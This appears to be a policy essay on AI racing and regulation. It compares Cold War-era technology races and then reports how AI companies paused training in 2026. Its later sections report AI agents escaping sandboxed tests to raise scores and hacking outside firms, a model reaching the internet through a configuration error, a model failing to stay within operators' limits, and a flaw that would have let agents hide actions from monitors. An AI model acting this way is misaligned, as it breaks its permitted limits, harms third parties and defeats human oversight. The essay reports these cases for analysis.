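"Regulation Sacrifice" is Abiri's name for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks it rests on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that moving faster makes the country safer. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a few months of extra speed bring very little advantage.

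An opponent of regulation could use the same figures against him. If China is only slightly behind, America could lose its lead through even a short delay. Fearon's argument makes losing the lead less frightening. A senator who accepts it can admit that a safety law might let China catch up and still vote for the law.

The new Congress in January 2027 will be more open to such laws. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The China objection matters most for winning these Republican votes.

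Some Republicans who stopped fearing China would still oppose regulation. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws said it was needed for innovation as well as for keeping pace with China, and donors would still fund candidates who agreed with them. But many people want AI rules for reasons unrelated to war, such as protecting children or jobs. The strategic case is one of several obstacles to regulation, and nobody knows how many votes depend on it.

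The bills now before Congress would not slow AI development much even if they passed. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have made large developers publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. It set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, one violation would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its daily spending on computing. The draft required developers to disclose risks before releasing a model, but not to get permission.

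A law would have to go further to affect the pace, for instance by requiring approval before a large training run or limiting how much computing power a developer may use. The claim that regulation lets China win is strongest against laws like these, because they would slow American companies down. A weaker strategic case for racing would therefore matter most for these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic would still want customers as much as before, but it could help Congress pass a law that slowed both at once, so that neither lost customers to the other by waiting.

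## Did earlier races slow when their strategic case weakened?

Governments have slowed races they were paying for once the reasons for them weakened, but often years late and sometimes only in part. The United States kept adding missiles for about six years after learning it was ahead of the Soviet Union, but it started cutting the Moon programme's budget before anyone had landed there. By contrast, the US government bought nearly all the early microchips, but commercial customers soon bought far more, and chips kept improving after the government's share of sales became small.

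### The missile gap

During the 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy and other Democrats claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. After taking office, Kennedy doubled the production capacity for Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos, and tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines, all with federal money.

His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it took him and his deputy three or four weeks to discover that the missile gap was in America's favour. The United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

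In September 1961, American intelligence agencies adopted a much lower count of Soviet missiles. The *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian, estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, saying he thought the Soviets already had about 50 and would have 250 by mid-1963.

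That same month, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967. The government later dropped the mobile version and put all 1,000 in silos.

McNamara did not think these missiles could win a nuclear war by disarming the enemy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises a January 1961 briefing in which he heard that attacking Soviet forces, even in a first strike, could not reliably protect the United States from unacceptable damage. He told Kennedy that a full disarming strike was almost certainly infeasible, because the United States could not destroy Soviet submarines at sea or enough well-protected missiles on land. The Soviets could also defeat the attempt cheaply. McNamara therefore accepted an argument close to Fearon's about AGI at the start of the build-up.

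He still rejected a "minimum deterrence" force, one just large enough to destroy Soviet cities in retaliation, because retaliation was only one of his reasons for buying missiles. If war broke out anyway, he wanted to be able to hit Soviet bomber bases and missile sites to limit the damage to America. He also thought a small force would make it harder to deter Soviet attacks on American allies.

But McNamara did use the logic of deterrence to reject much larger forces. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen by 1967. Together with the Navy's requests, this would have cost nearly $10 billion more than his plan over five years. By his middle estimate for 1967, his force and the larger one would each destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities after absorbing a Soviet attack. The larger force would also destroy 25% of protected missile sites instead of 7%, but McNamara did not think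 that was worth the money.

### Why 1,000?

McNamara later blamed uncertainty, telling WGBH that missiles took five to seven years from order to deployment, so he had to guess how many the Soviets might have by then. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 missiles would be enough, and McNamara conceded that Kaysen might have been right.

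The intelligence available in 1961 gives this explanation some support, because analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers within a few years. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, although the American build-up may have been one reason.

But McNamara's own memorandum weakens the explanation. He told Kennedy that once the factories had expanded, new Minutemen would take about 26 months to deliver, and that the United States would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. If he believed this, he could have ordered fewer missiles and waited.

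Politics explains the number better. McNamara recalled that one Air Force general wanted 10,000 Minutemen and that the Air Force chief had cut this to 3,000. Congress was also pressing McNamara to buy more. The journalist David Halberstam writes in *The Best and the Brightest* that McNamara told Kennedy 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress. Desmond Ball's history of the build-up, *Politics and Force Levels*, likewise attributes the size of the force largely to bargaining among the White House, the armed services and Congress.

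According to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara, Air Force generals also used his plan to target Soviet forces as a reason to ask for more missiles and bombers, just when he had realised that the build-up had to stop.

The number of American missiles eventually stopped rising. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on submarines. He said 400 warheads would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, while American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. In a planning document held by the National Security Archive, the number of launchers stays level until 1972.

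The missiles kept improving. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* proposed putting several independently targeted warheads on 400 of the 1,000 Minutemen. With three on each of those 400 and one on each of the others, the force would carry 1,800 warheads, so the race could continue without any more missiles.

A new enemy could also replace an old one as the reason for a weapons programme. In the 1967 speech, McNamara warned that a heavy American missile defence would make the Soviets build more missiles to overcome it. He then announced a smaller defence against China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

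The United States therefore ended up with 62% fewer Minutemen than the Air Force had requested, but two and a half times as many as Kaysen thought it needed. The 62% figure probably overstates the effect of the reasoning about deterrence, because the Air Force may have asked for more than it expected to get.

### Apollo

The Moon programme also depended entirely on federal money, but Kennedy's main reason for it was prestige. In November 1962 he argued with James Webb, the head of NASA, over whether the landing was the agency's top priority. According to Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy said, "I'm not that interested in space." He thought the enormous spending made sense only to beat the Soviets and show that America had overtaken them after starting behind.

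Some contractors wanted to go faster than NASA. McDonnell, which was building the two-man Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month, but Webb allowed only $16 million. Boeing offered to assign 7,000 people to the first stage of the Saturn rocket, but NASA planned to use 3,900. Webb said the aerospace industry had more capacity than NASA could use. These companies had good commercial reasons to hurry, but NASA was their only customer for the work and could tell them to slow down.

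By September 1963 Kennedy worried that the public had lost interest. He told Webb that the landing would look like a stunt unless the Russians did something spectacular. In a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he says that the government could defend it only by putting "a national security rather than a prestige label" on it. The security argument was a way to sell a project he wanted for other reasons. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) cautions that he was perhaps at his least enthusiastic when the recording was made.

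Two days after that meeting, Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. Congress then gave NASA about $5.1 billion for the year instead of the $5.7 billion it had requested. When he spoke with Webb, Kennedy had expected a cut of about this size to delay the programme by a year.

Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 made the moon landing a memorial to him, and President Lyndon Johnson protected it. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, fell to about 2.3% by 1969, when Apollo 11 landed, and was below 1% by 1975. Its annual appropriation fell from $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965 to about $4 billion in fiscal 1969, without adjusting for inflation.

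NASA met Kennedy's deadline because it had already paid for most of the development, but it cut back its later plans. It halted production of the Saturn V rocket in 1968 and cancelled three Moon landings in 1970. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

It is hard to say how much of this happened because the race with the Soviets mattered less. NASA's budget began to fall while a Soviet landing still seemed possible, and the Vietnam War and domestic programmes were competing for the same money. The cancellations after Apollo 11 are better evidence of a link, because America had won the race by then.

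### Supersonic airliners

Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the same week the airline Pan American signed up for Concorde, the aircraft Britain and France were developing together. The American project had almost no military purpose. Its supporters wanted prestige, jobs and exports, and the federal government agreed to pay about 90% of the cost of Boeing's prototypes.

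By 1971 many members of Congress objected to the cost and noise of supersonic flight and its possible effects on the atmosphere. They also doubted that airlines could make money from it. In March the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding. The House voted to revive it in May, but Boeing's chairman said that restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused. Boeing could have continued with its own money, but it did not expect to sell enough aircraft to justify the risk.

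Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner when Concorde and a Soviet rival, the Tu-144, had both been flying for about two years. American politicians were therefore able to quit a prestige race while other countries were still competing. This was easier than quitting a military race would have been, because a foreign airliner did not threaten anyone's survival.

Britain found Concorde much harder to leave, although public money paid for it too. A new Labour government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause, and British lawyers warned that France could sue. The estimated development cost rose from about £150 million to over £1 billion. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and only 14 ever flew for airlines, all for the national airlines of Britain and France.

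### Defence cuts after the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 removed the main enemy that American forces had spent over 40 years preparing to fight. US defence spending fell from about 6% of GDP in 1986 to 3% in 1999. Adjusted for inflation, the budget fell by about a third from its mid-1980s peak, and spending on new weapons fell by about two-thirds.

Part of that fall began before the Cold War ended, because Congress was trying to reduce the budget deficit. But cuts this deep probably could not have lasted through the 1990s if the Soviet Union had survived. The Air Force got 21 of the 132 B-2 stealth bombers it had planned to buy, and the Navy got three of its 29 planned Seawolf attack submarines.

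The companies that built these weapons shrank or combined. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, William Perry, then the deputy defence secretary, told executives to expect far fewer contractors. By the Pentagon's later count, mergers reduced the 51 large aerospace and defence contractors of the early 1990s to five. General Dynamics sold its fighter-jet business to Lockheed and returned a good deal of cash to shareholders. No contractor kept building bombers at its own expense, because the Pentagon was the only buyer.

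Contractors and their allies in Congress did save some programmes. Dick Cheney, defence secretary from 1989 to 1993, repeatedly tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, but Congress kept funding it. Congress bought more than one Seawolf submarine partly to protect shipyard jobs. Military spending recovered after the attacks of September 2001, when the government had a new reason to fight.

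### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and other components on a single chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version that was easier to manufacture. Two of the biggest early buyers were programs from the races described above, the Minuteman II missile program and the Apollo program, which both used chips in their guidance systems.

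John Tilton, an economist who studied the early semiconductor industry, compiled the prices, total sales and government shares below. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Year | Average price | Total sales | Government share | Government purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | None |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% | $35 million | $6 million |
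| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% | $78 million | $70 million |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% | $115 million | $197 million |

The government's share of chip purchases fell sharply, but its own purchases rose almost thirtyfold. Commercial buyers joined a growing market as prices fell, rather than replacing lost military demand. Prices fell partly because the government had bought the expensive early chips, which gave manufacturers the chance to learn how to make them cheaply.

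By the late 1970s the government's share of American semiconductor sales had dropped to about a tenth, so the defence cuts after the Cold War are a better test of whether chips needed military demand. The most advanced processor from Intel, the leading processor maker, had 2,300 transistors in 1971, 1.2 million in 1989 and 42 million in 2000. The number doubled about every 1.9 years between 1971 and 1989, and about every 2.3 years between 1989 and 2000. This is a slight slowdown at most, and choosing different chips or dates would change it.

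The chip industry also gave up a direct subsidy. In 1987 American chip companies founded Sematech, a research consortium, to catch up with Japan. The Pentagon gave it about $100 million a year, partly because it did not want American weapons to depend on foreign chips. The funding ended in 1996 at the consortium's suggestion, and the companies carried on without it. By then American manufacturers had recovered much of their lost market, so they needed the help less.

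### Does the source of funding explain the difference?

Judging from these cases, a government can end a race it pays for, but commercial demand can keep a technology advancing without much military money. The source of funding does not explain every outcome, though. Britain paid for Concorde but could not get out of the project, and American missile numbers kept rising after the original reason for rushing to build them had gone.

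The companies' ability to sell to other customers seems at least as important. The next table compares the programmes on that point and on how long spending or numbers took to stop growing.

| Programme | Customers besides governments | How quickly growth stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | None | About six years after the 1961 intelligence estimate |
| Apollo | None | Annual funding peaked about two years after Kennedy's doubts in 1963 |
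| US supersonic airliner | Airlines, but too few firm sales to pay for development | Immediately after the Senate vote in 1971 |
| Weapons after the Cold War | Very few | Spending was already falling when the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Integrated circuits | Makers of computers and many other products | It did not stop |

Boeing's airliner is the most useful case for separating the effects of funding and demand. Boeing wanted to build it as a civilian product, but stopped when Congress ended the public funding. It might have continued if airlines had been willing to pay enough. Private money will probably keep a race going only when investors expect enough paying customers, whatever the military reasons for it.

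Five cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when the writer chose them knowing how they ended. Microchips, for example, are famous because they succeeded. None of the five is a technology that companies funded mainly because they expected military demand and then abandoned when that demand disappeared. The military motive also weakened in different ways across the cases. Apollo and the supersonic airliner were mostly about prestige, and the government never stopped wanting chips for weapons.

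Private races can also slow for non-military reasons. American electricity companies ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the early 1970s, but later cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. Costs had risen, electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected, and safety regulation had become stricter, while the United States kept its nuclear weapons throughout. American telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending after the investment boom of the late 1990s collapsed, even though internet use grew every year.

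### How AI differs

Frontier AI looks much more like chips than like Apollo, because companies pay for most of it and already sell it mainly to private customers. The chip industry took more than 15 years to become that independent of the government. If the federal government told Anthropic to spend less, as Webb told McDonnell, it could not enforce that simply by withholding payments.

But the chip industry grew mainly from sales, whereas frontier AI companies have signed contracts they can pay for only if their revenue keeps growing. That could make AI more vulnerable to a financial crash, as telecommunications was. The contracts could also keep the spending going after the reasons for it had weakened, much as the treaty did for Concorde.

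The government also has more power over the sale of AI models than it had over ordinary chips in the 1960s. Texas Instruments did not need federal approval to put a new chip in an American radio, whereas a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nuclear power is a closer parallel here, since private companies owned most American reactors but needed a federal licence to run them.

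A clear counterexample to the pattern would be a privately funded technology that slowed because the military reason for it had weakened, while customers still wanted it and regulation stayed the same. In AI, governments would stop talking about a decisive military advantage and revenue from customers would keep growing as before, but the leading companies would slow the growth of their training compute within two or three years. That would suggest investors had been relying on the race with China more than the companies' accounts show.

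A public programme could also contradict the pattern by keeping its full budget long after losing its military purpose, with no treaty binding the government and few jobs at stake. The missile build-up is only a partial example, because McNamara still had some military reasons for more missiles and faced strong political pressure to buy them.

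## What happened when AI companies called for a slower pace in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their most advanced training for days or weeks, and their leaders asked the whole industry to slow down, but it did not. By December the leading developers had not agreed on a joint limit, the US government had refused to impose one, and new models were coming out at least as often as before. Security incidents and failed safety tests prompted most of the pauses, and no company cited a new view of nuclear deterrence.

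### The breach and the employees' letter

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. To get a higher score, the agents escaped the sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

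On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). A few days later the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company (Willison, 2026).

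The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI could therefore endorse the idea without giving anything up, and it did. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

### Two pauses in August

OpenAI went further on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that after the breach the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

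Anthropic had similar trouble. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Its staff discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

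### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei called for a general slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was speeding up the research that produces better AI, a process he feared could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

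He did not propose to stop training. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and he set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, for instance with limited exemptions from competition law, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.
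3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while guarding against secret cheating.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone. That step does not slow AI development by itself, but it makes later promises easier to check.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Most of the race would continue under Musk's version, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

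Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September, and had pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race his company was winning. A general slowdown would have helped Anthropic keep its lead, which is a reason to discount his call for one. That reason applies much less to delays that Anthropic imposed on itself alone, since those put its lead at risk.

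### How governments answered

Trump refused to slow down, repeating that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. On 29 September he presented a voluntary alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed it. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing".

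The accord included a weak form of Amodei's first step and left out the other two. A company could comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance. The reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

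The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. It would let each side warn the other about an accident, but it would not limit how fast either side builds AI.

### Which pauses ended

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It was broader than the August pause, covering nearly all training and testing of the company's most capable models and any internal use that let them operate software tools. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes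 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its operators' limits in internal tests. This was probably the biggest sacrifice OpenAI made for safety that year, because it gave up a finished product. But OpenAI kept competing, and by early December it had released GPT-6.2.

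Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make sure the model behaves as people intend.

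Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, which makes it the best example from these months of a company choosing to slow down. However, the summer's incidents had evidently changed what Anthropic considered safe enough.

Along with delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

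| What the company stopped | Why | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for upcoming models, summer | Hugging Face breach | Ended after two weeks, largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, summer | Security incidents | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September | A model reached the internet | Ended after 11 days |
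| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models, autumn | Weak detection of misuse | Still in force on 30 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Higher safety standard | Due to start in January |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would expose the company to lawsuits, so even this critic believes the delay is real. The post also describes a longer delay earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thought the company had probably lost a good part of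 its several-month lead as a result.

### Were evaluators installed?

Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access from 15 October and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, which raises an obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

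In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of the choices but argues that OpenAI has not given the assessors the employee-level access Altman promised in September. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) makes a similar complaint about both companies and blames their wish to protect intellectual property.

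In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found serious problems despite having limited access, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. Evaluators can only report such flaws, and each company still decides whether to keep training.

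### Two proposals for a limit

Altman and Brockman proposed a joint limit on the same day that Amodei published his second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even well-behaved AI could escape human control if its abilities exceeded people's by too much. They want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

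OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other tests to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

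Amodei instead wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release, and would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

### Did the pace change?

The next table lists prominent releases by three leading developers in the 79 days before Amodei's first essay and the 80 days from its publication.

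| Developer | 25 June to 11 September | 12 September to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 (by early December) |
| Anthropic | Opus 5, Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Four Gemini 4 models |

The total number of models released rose from five to eight. Only OpenAI released fewer models, and it had shelved one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access. Google then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), despite Hassabis's support for a slower pace.

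Counting releases is a crude measure, because companies decide what deserves a new name, and a list of smaller models would give different totals. Intervals between releases in one product line avoid part of that problem. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that, which shows no sign of a slowdown either.

Capital spending did not fall. Amazon and Alphabet left their 2026 forecasts unchanged between July and October, and Microsoft had cut its own only because suppliers were late. SpaceX, whose chief executive had written "Dario is right", planned to invest more than three times as much in 2027 as in 2026.

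Releases and capital spending both lag behind decisions. A model that came out in September had gone through most of its training before Amodei wrote on the subject, and the delay to Anthropic's pretraining could not affect releases until 2027. The record up to December therefore rules out a quick slowdown in releases or spending, but not a later one.

### How much the delays could matter

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a company that delays by six weeks loses between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers. That is a considerable loss for one company, but the delay matters much less for the industry as a whole because customers can buy from companies that did not wait.

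The 14-day rule is weaker. Suppose a developer produces a new frontier model every 182 days and each wait adds its full length to that cycle. A 14-day wait would reduce the pace by 7%, a 60-day wait by 25% and a 90-day wait by 33%. The real effects would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

Waiting periods would matter more if AI research became very fast. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, and AI could come to help more. If every new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a developer that relied on its newest model at each step could produce at most four generations a year, no matter how quickly its AI worked. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it would hardly constrain the developer.

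Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He assumes that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days.

### A test of fear, with the strategic case unchanged

The events of 2026 made frontier AI look more dangerous to the people building it, but they did not weaken the strategic case for racing, which Trump restated, or the commercial pressure on developers. The pauses show that companies can stop particular work for weeks, at some cost, when they fear losing control of it. They are poor evidence of what companies would do if governments accepted Fearon's argument. Trust in nuclear deterrence would remove one of a company's reasons to hurry, but it would not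 provide a reason to stop the way fear of an accident does.

Some of Amodei's reasons for building AI might remain if the strategic case for racing weakened. In his second essay, he rejects a complete pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Only the first is close to the strategic case. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei would keep building even if he did not fear China.

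OpenAI likewise gives several reasons for continuing. Altman and Brockman describe looking at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses", and say that competition between companies drives progress and prevents a concentration of power.

The strategic case for racing may have mattered more to the government's decision than to the companies'. Amodei's second step needs government help because competition law is an obstacle, and Trump rejected the idea with a slogan about winning. A president who thought the country could survive coming second might have been more willing to let American developers slow down together. But CNBC describes Trump as unwilling to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market, and confidence in nuclear deterrence would not have changed that.
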